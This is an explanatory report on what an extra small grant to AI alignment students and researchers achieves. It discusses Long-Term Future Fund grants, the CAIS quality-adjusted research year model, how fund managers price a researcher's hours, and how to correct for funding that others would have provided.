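# Small grants for AI alignment researchers and students: what an extra grant achieves, and whether other funders would pay

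## What do small alignment grants pay for, and what does it mean to ask about the marginal one?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and how to notice when they don't. Some of it is mathematical work on what goals and agents are, and some is experiments on language models, including interpretability, which means working out what a trained network computes by examining its internals. People enter the field by several routes. Some do a supervised undergraduate project or a master's thesis on the safety of language models, and some doctoral students in machine learning move into safety. Others join a short fellowship such as MATS, which began as an eight-week programme pairing newcomers with established researchers. Some study on their own from online courses or work as independent researchers. One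 person may do several of these in a row, and their living costs have to be covered at each step.

The funder has often had ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where it estimates they do the most good. An EA funder is a grantmaker whose staff, donors or aims come largely from that movement. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was the one that specialised in small AI safety grants. EA Funds, which housed it, counts more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and the fund's closure in August 2026, an average of about $42,000 a grant. The LTFF's successor typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*.

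The outgoing team of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) recalls in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that few other funders made grants in AI safety when the fund began. The fund was small at first. One round in the spring of 2020 made 13 grants totaling $488,350 (Long-Term Future Fund, *April 2020*, 2020). Bergal, Zhang and colleagues' *April 2023* (2023) counts 327 grants, totaling roughly $12 million, in the sixteen months from January 2022. The LTFF also paid for work outside alignment, including pandemics, forecasting and, in September 2022, a $4,000 grant for research on how creatine affects cognition. It therefore spent at most $35 million on alignment researchers.

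### What the money pays for

The smallest grants let students try research during a term or a summer. In November 2022 the LTFF gave an anonymous applicant $7,500 as a "fall semester stipend" for AI safety research, partly on how well models hold up against inputs designed to fool them. The published entry does not give the applicant's level of study. The fund also paid people who organised such projects for others. In June 2022, for instance, it gave $60,000 for paid internships in which Oxford students tried supervised safety research.

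A career-transition grant, also called an upskilling grant, covers living costs while a person studies or tries out alignment work full time for some months. In September 2022, Brian Porter received $60,000 to spend a year moving from academic philosophy into alignment research, and Dan Valentine received $25,000 for a twelve-month transition. Other funders now offer these grants too, including BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. In *Career Transition Grants*, BlueDot asks applicants for a proposal of one or two pages. Grantees must have no other job, send a short update every week, have a longer conversation every three months and write a report at the end. BlueDot wants applicants to talk to people in the field, try short projects and apply for jobs, and warns them against "six months alone with a laptop".

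Doctoral students who already have a funded place can apply for a top-up grant, which adds to their stipend. Ondrej Bajgar's, in May 2022, was $11,579 over two years of an AI safety doctorate at Oxford. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), the fund manager Adam Gleave described a $41,869 grant to another Oxford doctoral student, whose stipend was £15,000 a year. The student expected to spend it on home-office equipment, a cleaning service and meal replacements that would save time on cooking. The hope was that this would leave more hours for research.

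Full doctoral funding costs much more. The same 2021 round included $250,000 for Amon Elders to take a doctorate in computer science with a focus on AI safety. Other grants fund only part of a doctorate. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, in *December 2021*, reported $90,000 for Chad DeChant, a final-year student at Columbia who had changed adviser to work on getting AI agents to report their own actions accurately, and whose new adviser had no grant that could support him.

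Finally, the LTFF paid salaries to independent researchers. John Wentworth received $180,000 in September 2022 for a year's work on applications of "natural abstraction", roughly the idea that very different learning systems will learn the same high-level concepts. Garrett Baker received $96,000 for a year's work a month later.

One year can cost $25,000 for one person and $180,000 for another, partly because of a rule of thumb that Bergal and colleagues published in 2023. Fund managers often estimated what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry, in the same place, and took about 70% of that. If the applicant's request was close to this figure, they paid it. Otherwise they considered changing the amount, and were more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one. An applicant who lived in a cheap city and asked for little could therefore get a small grant for reasons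 that had little to do with how promising the research was. The managers wanted to pay enough that good people would not simply take industry jobs, but little enough to deter what they called grifters.

### Who else might pay

A non-EA source is a university, government, company or foundation that would fund the student for its own reasons. Such sources are plentiful for doctorates, at least in principle. Gleave's 2021 list included government fellowships, university bursaries, private endowments and academic advisers' research grants. Companies pay mainly by hiring. Caleb Parikh, then director of EA Funds, wrote in 2023 that some grantees could earn over $400,000 a year for similar research at AI laboratories. Among foundations, Schmidt Sciences was offering grants of up to $5 million for technical work on trustworthy AI, according to the directory *Funding*, last updated in March 2026.

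EA and non-EA money can be hard to tell apart, especially when a grant goes to a student's adviser. In 2021 the LTFF gave David Krueger, newly appointed at Cambridge, up to $200,000 for computing and for doctoral students in his new group. A student paid from that grant would appear to have ordinary university funding, because the offer letter would come from Cambridge. Anyone who took this student as proof that universities pay for alignment doctorates would be mistaking EA money for an alternative to it.

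The EA funders' money also partly overlaps. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022, so the two were not independent sources for an applicant who could turn to either. For Krueger's group, the LTFF arranged with another grantmaker, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, that the first $120,000 of any money that fund gave him would go back to the LTFF.

Newer money is even harder to classify by source. In 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund team described billions of dollars that employees of AI companies may give away. It is unclear whether to count this as company money, because it comes from company shares but the employees decide where it goes, and only some of them will share EA aims. The team also sent part of the fund's remaining balance to Lightcone Commons, a platform on which several donors fund projects in the same round and split the cost when they want the same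 one. When donors split a grant this way, there may be no single answer to who paid for it. The donors in the first round include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and several who are anonymous.

When judging a grant, how the payer is classified matters less than whether it would have supported this person anyway and what it would otherwise have done with the money.

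### The average grant and the next one

The marginal value of a fund is what its next dollar or grant achieves, which can be very different from what its grants have achieved on average.

Suppose a fund has money for ten grants of equal size. It ranks its applicants by how much good it expects from each, in arbitrary units, and the top ten score 100, 60, 40, 30, 20, 15, 12, 10, 7 and 6, an average of 30. The eleventh applicant, whom the fund turns down, scores 5. If a donor is impressed by the ten grants and gives enough for one more, the gift adds 5 units, although the donor might reasonably have expected 30. The average across all eleven grants would still be nearly 28, so the donor couldn't tell from it how little the gift had added.

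Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) warned donors in a footnote to *May 2023 to March 2024* that the grants they had chosen to highlight were likely to be unrepresentative of the average grant, "and certainly of our marginal grant". Success stories in a funder's report are evidence about its top-ranked grants rather than the lowest-ranked ones, which are what an extra donation would pay for.

Which grant is marginal depends on how much money the fund has. A funder rejects applications whose expected value per dollar is below its funding bar, and the LTFF's bar moved a lot. It rose at the end of 2022, when less money was available for this kind of work. Bergal and colleagues calculated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. By mid-2023 the fund was so short of money that it had put on hold roughly the lowest 40% of the grants that did clear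 the bar. An extra donation then would have paid for people the fund had already judged worth funding. The same donation in early 2022 would have gone to weaker applications, so an estimate for "the marginal LTFF grant" is of little use without a date.

The ten-grant example assumes that the managers can rank people correctly in advance, which is doubtful. EA Funds expects most early-stage grants to yield little or nothing, with the occasional big success making up for the rest, and nobody knows beforehand which grant that will be. Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers, wrote in 2023 that he had never been very excited about the directions Alexander Turner chose for his alignment research, but he thought the fund's several grants to Turner were probably among its best in recent years. If managers could not rank applicants at all, the eleventh grant would have the same expected value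 as the average of the ten. The better they are at ranking, the wider the gap between the average grant and the next one. Real funds presumably fall somewhere in between, which makes the marginal grant worse than the average, but perhaps not six times worse.

### What would have happened anyway

A grant achieves only the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it, which is called the counterfactual. For an excellent student, this difference can be very small.

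If the applicant who scored 100 is so strong that she had a 95% chance of getting a university scholarship to do the same work, the fund's grant adds, on average, only 5 of the research's 100 units of value. A grant to the rejected eleventh applicant would have added just as much if he had no other way to fund his work. (This leaves out what the university does with the scholarship money it saves, which can change the answer considerably.) A fund that wants to know its marginal value therefore needs to rank applicants by what each grant would achieve rather than by talent.

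Gleave made much the same point about real doctoral students in 2021. He wrote that most talented researchers get funding for a doctorate from other sources. He expected that the LTFF's doctoral grants had usually just got people onto a programme sooner, without changing their long-run careers. This is a fund manager's impression, not a measurement, but he had little reason to understate the value of his own grants.

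Amon Elders was an exception for administrative reasons. He had five offers, including from Oxford and Cambridge, but as a non-UK citizen after Brexit he was ineligible for most of the usual funding. The deadlines for the rest fell earlier in the year, so applying would have meant waiting a year. The same $250,000 might have made almost no difference to an equally gifted British applicant.

The alternative to a grant isn't always another grant, either. Kristaps Zilgalvis, a student from Belgium, received $250,000 from the LTFF in 2021 for an undergraduate degree in biology in California. He had told the fund that without the grant he would work for a few years first or take out a large loan. If so, the grant let him start earlier or avoid debt, and he might well have done the degree anyway. Joseph Bloom received $50,000 in early 2023 for six months of interpretability research. His alternatives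 were money from elsewhere or a job at an AI safety organisation. The manager who assessed him thought such a job would generally be more productive than independent research and encouraged him to apply for some. If an organisation had been ready to hire him, the grant could have left the field slightly worse off. The manager supported the grant because the jobs were competitive and, in the manager's view, Bloom would probably not get one.

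Funders sometimes adjust for this. While the LTFF was considering a year's stipend for an anonymous biosecurity researcher, someone else agreed to cover most of the year, so the LTFF paid only the remaining $17,000 (Zhang and colleagues, 2024). When Parikh assessed a grant for a $72,827 workshop for alignment researchers run by Conjecture, an AI company, he cut his cost-effectiveness estimate to about a quarter of what it would otherwise have been. He had doubts about the company's leadership, and he suspected it might have held the workshop anyway and would use the grant to free its own money for less valuable things. He did not claim the discount was particularly reliable.

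To judge an extra grant, we therefore need to ask what the work is worth and how much of it the grant causes. The two questions need different evidence. The worth of the work depends on the researcher, the topic and the year the research is done. How much of it the grant causes depends on who else was ready to pay and, as Elders found, on things like passports and application deadlines.

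## How can the value of a training grant be estimated?

A student who receives a grant this year may do her most useful research in ten years, or may never do any. To value the grant, a funder has to guess how likely she is to become a researcher, what she will work on and how good she will be, and then compare this with the career she would have had without the money. Most funders make these guesses informally. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) is probably the fullest public attempt to write them down. It is a model that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, commissioned to help it choose between programmes.

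### Counting in research years

The modellers' unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of work, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning field. The scientist works at peak productivity, does the research now rather than later, and studies something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to fool them). A year that differs in these respects counts for more or less than one QARY.

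To value a career, the modellers multiply several factors together at each point in time and add up the results over the 60 years after the programme starts:

QARYs per participant = ∫ from 0 to 60 of (research labour × scientist-equivalence × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) dt

Research labour is the amount of research the person does, where 1 is a full working year. Scientist-equivalence weights that work by job. The modellers set it at 1 for a research scientist, 10 for a professor and 0.1 for an engineer or a doctoral student, so an hour of a professor's work counts as much as 100 hours of an engineer's. Ability weights the work by person, and relevance weights it by topic. CAIS gives a relevance of 10 to research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model and can trigger with a particular input, and 0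 to topics that it thinks have little to do with safety.

The other three factors change over a career. People early in their careers produce less than they will at their peak. In the model, research becomes 20% less valuable with each year of delay, for reasons explained below. Some people also leave AI, so the modellers multiply by the chance that the person is still working in the field.

The benefit of a programme is the number of QARYs the modellers expect with it, minus the number they expect without it. They give a simple example. A programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each will graduate in two years and work until year 60, which makes 58 years. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and so counts as 0.02 of one. Ability, relevance and productivity all stay at 1, nobody leaves AI, and there is no discount for time. Each student's expected contribution is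 then

0.02 × 1 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs.

Without the programme, the students would have had the same careers but worked on topics with a relevance of 0, so they would have contributed no QARYs. The programme's benefit is 10 × (1.16 − 0) = 11.6 QARYs. It cost $0.2 million, so its cost-effectiveness is 11.6 ÷ 0.2 = 58 QARYs per $1 million.

The 11.6 is an expected value. There is an 82% chance (0.98 multiplied by itself ten times) that none of the ten students becomes a scientist and the programme achieves nothing, while a single success is worth 58 QARYs. The programme's whole benefit comes from changing what the scientists work on, since it doesn't make anyone more likely to become one. If half of them would have worked on adversarial robustness anyway, the benefit would halve.

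### The results, and why stipends beat a doctorate

The modellers then replaced these toy assumptions with estimates for four programmes. The Atlas Fellowship was a ten-day programme for high-school students that came with a scholarship. MLSS was CAIS's own summer course on machine learning safety for undergraduates, which it has since replaced. The third programme, a student group, is a composite of expensive, demanding clubs at top universities. The fourth gave stipends to undergraduates who had a safety research project to work on. For comparison, the modellers added two hypothetical grants that pay researchers directly to work on trojans, one for a talented scientist for a year and one for a talented doctoral student for five years.

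| Programme | QARYs per $1 million | Expected QARYs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate stipends | 340 | 17 | $50,000 |
| Research scientist, one year | 170 | 84 | $500,000 |
| Student group | 140 | 50 | $350,000 |
| Doctoral student, five years | 35 | 8.7 | $250,000 |
| MLSS course | 19 | 6.4 | $330,000 |
| Atlas Fellowship | 4.7 | 43 | $9,000,000 |

The estimate for stipends changed greatly as the modellers added assumptions. When they counted each student at 1.16 QARYs, as in the simple example, stipends produced 560 QARYs per $1 million. Adding estimates of the students' chances of getting into top doctoral programmes and research jobs, with and without the stipend, raised this to 2,600. Adjusting for ability and relevance raised it to 18,000. Accounting for lower productivity early on, people leaving the field and the discount for time then cut it by a factor of about 50, to 340.

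The stipends produce about ten times as many QARYs per dollar as the doctoral grant because they cost much less. At the stage where each student counted for 1.16 QARYs, the stipends produced 28 in total, which implies about 24 students at a little over $2,000 each. Each stipend therefore produces about 0.7 QARYs in the final estimate. The doctoral grant produces 8.7, roughly twelve times as many per person, but costs about 120 times as much.

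Some readers were puzzled that one year of a scientist's time could be worth 84 research years while five years of a doctoral student's came to less than nine. One of the modellers explained the arithmetic in the comments. The recipients in both cases have ten times the average ability and work on a topic with ten times the relevance, so each of their years starts at 100. For the scientist, the time discount over a single year and a slight shortfall in productivity bring this down to 84. For the doctoral student, the modeller gave a rough version:

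100 × 0.5 (productivity) × 0.1 (scientist-equivalence) × 5 years × 0.5 (time discount) = 12.5

The modeller wrote that more exact inputs would bring this to 8.4, close to the 8.7 in the published results. The factor of 0.1 lowers the estimate the most. The defence given in another reply was that few doctoral students become scientists, and that the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations as the average new PhD. That may be fair as an average, but a funder choosing among applicants wants to know about the students it would pick.

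The modellers also lower the doctoral grant's score by assuming that its benefits end with the funding, although they credit a $2,000 stipend with changing the rest of a student's career. They estimate that someone who finishes a doctorate is worth about 0.67 of a scientist on average, partly because even a small chance of becoming a professor adds a lot to that figure. Suppose our doctoral student kept her tenfold ability and continued to work on trojans. At a 20% discount, the years after the fifth are together worth about 1.47 years of work today, so her later career would be worth up to 0.67 × 100 × 1.47, or about 98 QARYs. If the grant were responsible for only a tenth of that, its score would more than double. Funders usually pay for doctorates in the hope of a later career, so leaving it out makes the doctoral grant a poor benchmark for the stipends.

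### How much the inputs can bear

The modellers say they surveyed practitioners and drew on the expertise of CAIS staff, but that most of their assumptions were second-hand guesses made after "a short moment of thought", which they then adjusted to fit together. The organisers of Atlas were too busy to discuss the assumptions about their programme. The modellers tried to compensate by leaning towards optimism, but Atlas still ranked last. The course run by CAIS, their client, ranked second to last, so there is little sign that they favoured it.

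They also tested the model by changing its inputs. For example, they raised and lowered the students' job prospects by about a third, and fixed costs other than labour by a factor of about three. Most results barely changed. Only the student group's results changed by a factor of three or more, when they altered how much a scientist counts relative to other jobs. This is limited reassurance, because nobody knows the students' job prospects well and a third is a small change to test. In the simple example, the estimated benefit doubles if an undergraduate's chance of becoming a scientist is 4% instead of 2%, and falls to a quarter if it is 0.5%.

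Relevance matters far more than any of these. In the model, a 10% chance of moving a student from a useless topic to one with a relevance of 100 has the same value as a 1% chance of moving her to one with a relevance of 1,000. Researchers disagree about the merits of safety topics on roughly this scale, and the modellers accept that two plausible views could give final results that differ by a factor of a thousand. The doctoral grant produces 3.5 QARYs per $1 million if the funder thinks trojans are no more relevant than adversarial robustness, and 350 if the funder thinks they are a hundred times as relevant. The higher figure is slightly above the published one for stipends.

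The assumption that the doctoral student has ten times average ability is just as important, and harder to justify. The modellers say it means that the programme reliably selects unusually productive researchers. But they add in a footnote that although researchers' records may turn out to differ by several orders of magnitude, one might be much less confident about such differences in advance. The model gives the undergraduates on stipends roughly average ability. At average ability, the doctoral student would also produce only 3.5 QARYs per $1 million, and the stipends would look about a hundred times better than the doctorate.

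The modellers also assume that without the grant, neither the scientist nor the doctoral student would do anything relevant to safety. If the student would otherwise have worked on adversarial robustness, the estimate falls by only a tenth, because the relevance of her work rises from 1 to 10 instead of from 0 to 10. If she would have worked on trojans anyway with a university's money, the grant adds no research unless the university puts the money it saves to good use.

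One reader searched the published code for the tenfold ability, one of the inputs that matter most, and couldn't find it. The reader wrote that every ability setting in the parameter files was equal to one, and so was the average ability when printed out. The reader then asked, "Where is the 10x coming from?" Nobody replied. There may be an innocent explanation. The assumption must have entered the calculation somewhere, because a figure of 84 for one scientist-year is impossible without a factor of about 100. Another reader asked which of the critical inputs came from CAIS's own views and which from evidence that the programmes had gathered. The answer would be more useful than the results of the robustness tests to anyone deciding whether to rely on the ranking.

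Even if every input were right, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* would not show what one more stipend achieves, because its results are averages over a whole programme of a given size. In the model, ability falls as a programme takes on more students, but the figure of 340 is for a $50,000 programme with about two dozen people, and there is no reason to expect the same from a $5 million one. The model also covers only technical research, which puts Atlas at a disadvantage because it mainly taught rationality and had broader aims than producing safety researchers.

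### What a later year is worth

The research discount rate is how much less research counts for each year it is delayed. At the modellers' rate of 20%, a year of work starting eight years from now, when today's undergraduate might be finishing a doctorate, counts for about 17% as much as the same work done today. In the simple example, the discount alone cuts the result from 58 QARYs per $1 million to 2.9.

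The argument for 20% is that new research fields often grow exponentially at first, and a person who joins a field of three has far more influence on its direction than one who joins a field of three hundred. The modellers suggest that if mechanistic interpretability had started a year earlier, it would have had 20% more researchers by then. They find even 30% plausible, and someone who expects very powerful AI soon would use a higher figure. The interpretability figure is a guess about what would have happened, and it applies best to people who start a field, which few recipients of undergraduate stipends will do.

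There is a reasonable case that a year of safety research becomes more valuable over time, because the best research may need more advanced models or better concepts than we have. The modellers replied in 2023 that researchers could already learn much from existing language models, which showed forms of deception and power-seeking. They added that benchmarks and evaluations would carry over to new kinds of AI, but agreed that better models would make some safety research more relevant. At their discount rate, a year of research done in October 2026 is worth only about half as much as one done when they published, although researchers can now study much more capable systems.

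If research became 20% more valuable each year instead of 20% less, a year of work eight years from now would be worth 4.3 years today, about 26 times its value under the modellers' rate. Over a whole career, the reversed rate gives absurd results. The ten undergraduates in the simple example would produce more than 60,000 QARYs, over four fifths of them in the ten years before they retire, in the 2070s and 2080s. Hardly anyone who thinks safety research will be easier in a few years believes it will keep getting more valuable for that long. A single constant rate is therefore a poor way to state the disagreement, which is about when safety research will be most useful.

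The discount rate matters much more when choosing between training an undergraduate and paying an established scientist than when choosing among student programmes, most of which produce researchers at about the same time. The exception is the student group, which ranks first at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones, because some of its members are already doctoral students who will do research soon.

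### Pricing a researcher's hour

Fund managers have used much simpler methods. In the Long-Term Future Fund's report of May 2021, Adam Gleave explained how he priced top-up grants for doctoral students. He expected $20,000 a year to buy between 2 and 8 extra hours of productive work a week. Over a 50-week year, that gives

2 hours × 50 weeks = 100 hours, or $200 an hour

8 hours × 50 weeks = 400 hours, or $50 an hour.

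He compared these prices with what he would pay for an hour of the median junior safety researcher's time. He would be very excited to pay $50, still weakly in favour at $100, and lean against at $200. If we take $100 as the most he would pay, $20,000 has to buy 200 hours, or about 4 a week over a year. Ondrej Bajgar's smaller top-up, $11,579 over two years, would need to buy only a little over an hour a week.

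Gleave added that he could easily go four times higher or lower depending on the candidate. That range is so wide that nearly every decision depends on how promising the candidate seems. He might pay $400 an hour for a student he thought very promising, so the grant would be worth making even if it bought only two hours a week. If he thought the student was weak, his limit might be $25, and even eight hours a week would not be enough. The estimate of hours saved matters only for students in the middle, and it is also a guess, because a student who no longer has to cook may well spend some of that time resting.

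He would also rather have ten researchers who each produce 1.1 units of research than eleven who each produce one, because every additional person has to keep up with the others, and because a field's reputation depends partly on the average quality of its members. This favours top-ups over funding new entrants. But he also estimated a chance of about 25% that the Oxford student he was funding would not move to directly important work within three years. If we count only the hours of students who do move, a price of $100 an hour becomes $133.

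Gleave's method can be used to compare a top-up with paying for a whole doctorate. A grant of $250,000 over five years buys about 10,000 hours of a student's time, so each hour costs $25, compared with $100 for a top-up. But the full grant buys no extra hours if the student would otherwise have got a scholarship. The top-up is therefore the cheaper way to buy research unless at least one full grant in four goes to a student who would not otherwise have done the doctorate. Gleave believed that such cases were rare.

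The advantage of his rule over the QARY model is that a manager can apply it in a few minutes and see at once which number most affects the result. However, it leaves the student's later career out of the calculation. He mentioned that a better record during a doctorate can lead to better jobs, particularly in universities, but he put no figure on this.

### Newer attempts

Few people have accepted the modellers' invitation to publish rival estimates. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Austin (2025) complained that cost-effectiveness calculations were still rare in AI safety, though they allowed that funders might be making them privately. They valued videos in quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar, multiplying the minutes watched by scores for the importance of the audience, how well the video conveyed its message, and how far they agreed with the message.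 They started with videos because data on them was easiest to get, and planned to compare training programmes later.

Michaël Trazzi, one of the creators they had rated, replied in the comments that they had undercounted the viewing time of his short videos by a factor of about ten and had put his costs at $24,000 instead of $8,000. With his figures, his score rose from 18 to 389. Abramovitch said he was happy to correct data but would not lower the cost, because he counted the weeks Trazzi had worked unpaid, and he now put it at $26,000. If Trazzi was right about the viewing time and Abramovitch about the cost, the score would be about 120, nearly seven times the published one. These figures were for past work, on a platform that counts every view. Estimates of what a student will be doing in 2035 presumably contain larger errors, which no one can yet correct.

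In 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, who was deciding whether to go into AI safety, built a calculator that goes further than the QARY by estimating how much good the research does. With cautious settings, it values the student's own career in the field as highly as $13.6 million in donations to effective global health charities. Some inputs are based on real data, such as a study of Norwegian academics that the student used to assume that new researchers produce only 0.3 times as much as the average. But the result also depends on an assumption that each doubling of all safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by 5%. The student took that figure from a range suggested in an online comment, and admitted that nobody has measured it. Stopping at research years, as the CAIS modellers did, at least avoids that assumption.

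### Why most grantmakers rely on judgement

Grantmakers rarely make an estimate like this for a single application. In 2023, one LTFF manager guessed that the fund's managers made explicit calculations for 5% to 20% of grants. A manager often gets several similar applications and doesn't need to repeat the calculations for each. Another manager had made estimates for whole classes of grant, such as independent research, and then applied rough rules to individual cases.

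A third manager compared each application with a grant that was only just worth making. If the application cost three times as much, the manager asked whether funding it would do more good than three of those grants. This is still a cost-effectiveness estimate, but it doesn't require estimating the absolute value of a year of research, which is the weakest part of the CAIS model. It is also about as much analysis as a $7,500 student stipend justifies.

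The larger funders do not seem to have a formula either. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) is by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving whose team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, largely to bring people into AI safety. She argues that if you can persuade an equally talented friend to spend a career in the field, in a small part of the time you would have spent on research, you nearly double your lifetime impact. Stipends do well in the CAIS model for the same reason, since a small cost now can change decades of work. She uses surveys and many conversations with people in the field to show that such persuasion is practical. But she writes that she has no "rigorous method of comparing" this kind of work with direct research, and offers her own and her colleagues' intuitions instead.

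Their intuitions may still be very useful. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment appeal for Coefficient Giving, points out that its staff have made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, have seen the results, and have private information about the people they fund. An outside modeller lacks this experience and information. *Effective Altruism Funds*, a donor guide from the charity recommender Giving What We Can, similarly argues for leaving the choice to specialists because the field moves fast and impact is hard to measure. Giving What We Can had evaluated the LTFF in 2023 and decided to rely on it. It has not yet evaluated the fund's successor, which has new managers, and does not apply its earlier conclusion to the new fund. That seems right, because a case based on the managers' judgement has to be made again when the managers change.

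Many grantmakers tolerate failure, as EA Funds promises the LTFF's successor will, and bet on a few big successes. Coefficient Giving calls this hits-based giving, and Jeremy Klemin listed it among the concepts essential to its grantmaking in its newsletter in late 2025. Grantmakers can take this approach and still calculate a grant's value, though people sometimes treat it as a reason not to. The CAIS modellers' simple example is a bet of this kind, with a 2% chance of success for each student. But hits-based grantmakers can't judge a grant by its most likely result, which for most students will be close to nothing.

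It also makes a grantmaker's judgement hard to check. Suppose one grant in a hundred is a great success and the rest achieve nothing. A manager who makes 50 grants then has about a 60% chance of never seeing a success, and this record would look the same as that of a manager with no judgement. One early success would be almost as weak as evidence. With several hundred grants, the difference between a manager with good judgement and one with none should begin to show, if someone follows up what the recipients went on to do.

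## What is a grant worth if someone else would have paid?

If a university would have paid for the same doctoral research, a fund's grant displaces the university's money and adds only whatever the university does with the scholarship money it saves. To correct for this displacement, a manager who has already judged what the research is worth also needs to estimate the chance that the other funder would have paid and the value of what that funder does with the money instead.

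### Correcting for the other funder

Call the chance d. With probability 1 − d, nobody else would have paid, and the grant adds the full value of the work. With probability d, the work would have happened anyway, and the grant adds only the other funder's alternative. On average,

net value = (1 − d) × value of the funded work + d × value of what the other funder does with the money it keeps.

The charity evaluator GiveWell, which works mainly on global health, bases its correction on the same two estimates. Its *Revisiting leverage* (2018) uses "funging" for spending that crowds out another funder's money, and "leverage" for spending that draws more in.

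Here is a constructed example. A doctoral student's research is worth 35 QARYs per $1 million, the figure from the CAIS model, and there is an 80% chance that a government scholarship would have paid for it. If the scholarship goes instead to a student whose work has nothing to do with alignment, the grant is worth

0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 0 = 7 QARYs per $1 million.

If it goes to an equally good alignment student, the grant is worth

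0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 35 = 35 QARYs per $1 million.

An alignment funder therefore loses far more by displacing a government than by displacing a funder with the same aims. The first calculation values the other student's work at zero only because she does no alignment research. She might cure a disease, and a donor who cares about that should use a higher number.

The second calculation slightly overstates the grant's value. A like-minded funder is presumably already paying for the best applicants it has, so the money it saves will go to the next applicant on its list. If that applicant's research is worth 15, the grant is worth 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 15 = 19. The table gives the result for other values of d, in QARYs per $1 million.

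| Chance that the other funder would have paid | It funds unrelated work (0) | It funds its next alignment applicant (15) | It funds an equally good alignment student (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 50% | 17.5 | 25 | 35 |
| 80% | 7 | 19 | 35 |
| 95% | 1.75 | 16 | 35 |

If the other funder is a government, the manager needs to know d quite precisely, because the grant is worth four times as much when d is 80% as when it is 95%. The grant's value hardly depends on d if the other funder is like-minded, but it depends a lot on how good that funder's next grant would be.

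GiveWell (2021) gives donors a similar example, in which GiveWell has $15 million to allocate and its first choice is a $5 million vitamin A programme. If you give $50 to that programme, GiveWell needs to give it $50 less, and that $50 goes to its second choice, malaria nets. Your donation therefore increases the funding for nets and leaves the vitamin A programme with the same total.

The same reasoning affects how to evaluate a fund. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, has said openly that its Emerging Challenges Fund often supports projects that others would have funded. So when Townsend (2023) assessed the fund for Giving What We Can in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, he also looked at Longview's other grants, because a donation to the fund would partly end up supporting them. He argued that it can still be right for Longview to fund a project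 in place of another good grantmaker, for instance if Longview can give the grantee more support. He was confident that Longview coordinated with other funders, but he had not checked detailed examples.

An alignment funder may also count the released scholarship as having negative value if it goes to a student who makes AI systems more powerful without making them safer. In the example with d at 80%, the grant does net harm by the funder's standards if that student's work is worth less than −8.75 QARYs per $1 million.

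University money isn't always lost to alignment, though. Many doctoral students are paid from an adviser's research grant. If the adviser works on safety, the money saved on one student may well pay for another in the same group, which is close to the right-hand column of the table. A national scholarship open to every subject belongs in the left-hand column, because it would go to the next person on the list, whatever their field.

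The probability d is the chance that someone else would have paid for the same work, which can be much lower than the chance that they would have paid for the same person. A student might be almost certain of a place in a laboratory that studies something unrelated to safety. Adam Gleave wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report that many doctoral students end up in such laboratories, and that he had advised applicants to care more about the quality of a programme than about whether they could study the topic they thought important. For a student who would have followed that advice, a grant tied to a safety topic could be worth nearly its full value, even though she would have had enough money without it.

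Estimating d is hard even in global health, where bednet distributions are large and public. In 2018 GiveWell guessed that if the Against Malaria Foundation did not pay for its marginal distribution, there was about a 60% chance that someone else would, which is d. For seasonal malaria medicine it put d at about 30%. GiveWell had some evidence for the first guess, since other funders had paid for some of the distributions that the foundation considered but did not fund. An alignment fund could similarly check how many of the applicants it turned down who had doctoral offers found other funding. The resulting estimate would probably be too low for the people it does fund, since they should be more attractive to other funders too.

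### A different career, an earlier start or an easier life

So far we have assumed that the student either does the research or doesn't. But a grant can affect her in three ways. It can change her career, so that she does safety research she would never otherwise have done, let her start sooner, or make the same career more comfortable.

An earlier start is worth more if research loses value quickly. At the CAIS modellers' discount rate of 20% a year, a career that begins a year late is worth 80% as much as one that begins now. A grant that brings a career forward by a year is therefore worth about a fifth of what it would be worth if the student would otherwise never have entered the field. For the doctoral student in our example, this is again 7 QARYs per $1 million.

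This result matches the earlier one because both follow the displacement formula. If a scholarship is certain to arrive next year, d is 80%, so the grant adds 20% of the value of her research plus 80% of the value of whatever the scholarship pays for instead. If the scholarship is certain to arrive in two years, d is 64%. So a manager can treat "she'll get money eventually" as a somewhat weaker version of "she'd get money now".

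If Gleave was right that most of the LTFF's doctoral grants only helped people enter a programme sooner, typically by a year, then those grants were worth about a fifth of what one would calculate by crediting the LTFF with the whole doctorate. The fraction would be a twentieth at a discount rate of 5%, and nearly a third at 30%. The grants would be worth more if the money saved went to safety research.

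A grant that only brings someone's work forward can be small. In the same round, the Long-Term Future Fund paid Toby Bonvoisin $18,000 for the first seven months of an Oxford doctorate on how viruses spread in hospitals. His offer had come too late for other funding for those months, and without the grant he would have had to borrow or postpone. Consider again our doctoral student, whose five years cost $250,000 and produce about 8.7 QARYs. If $25,000 lets her start a year earlier and a university pays for the rest, the gain is about 1.7 QARYs, or 70 per $1 million. This is twice the figure for funding the entire doctorate, even if that larger grant displaced no other funding. But if she would otherwise have taken out a loan, she would have done the same research at the same time, and the grant only saves her from debt.

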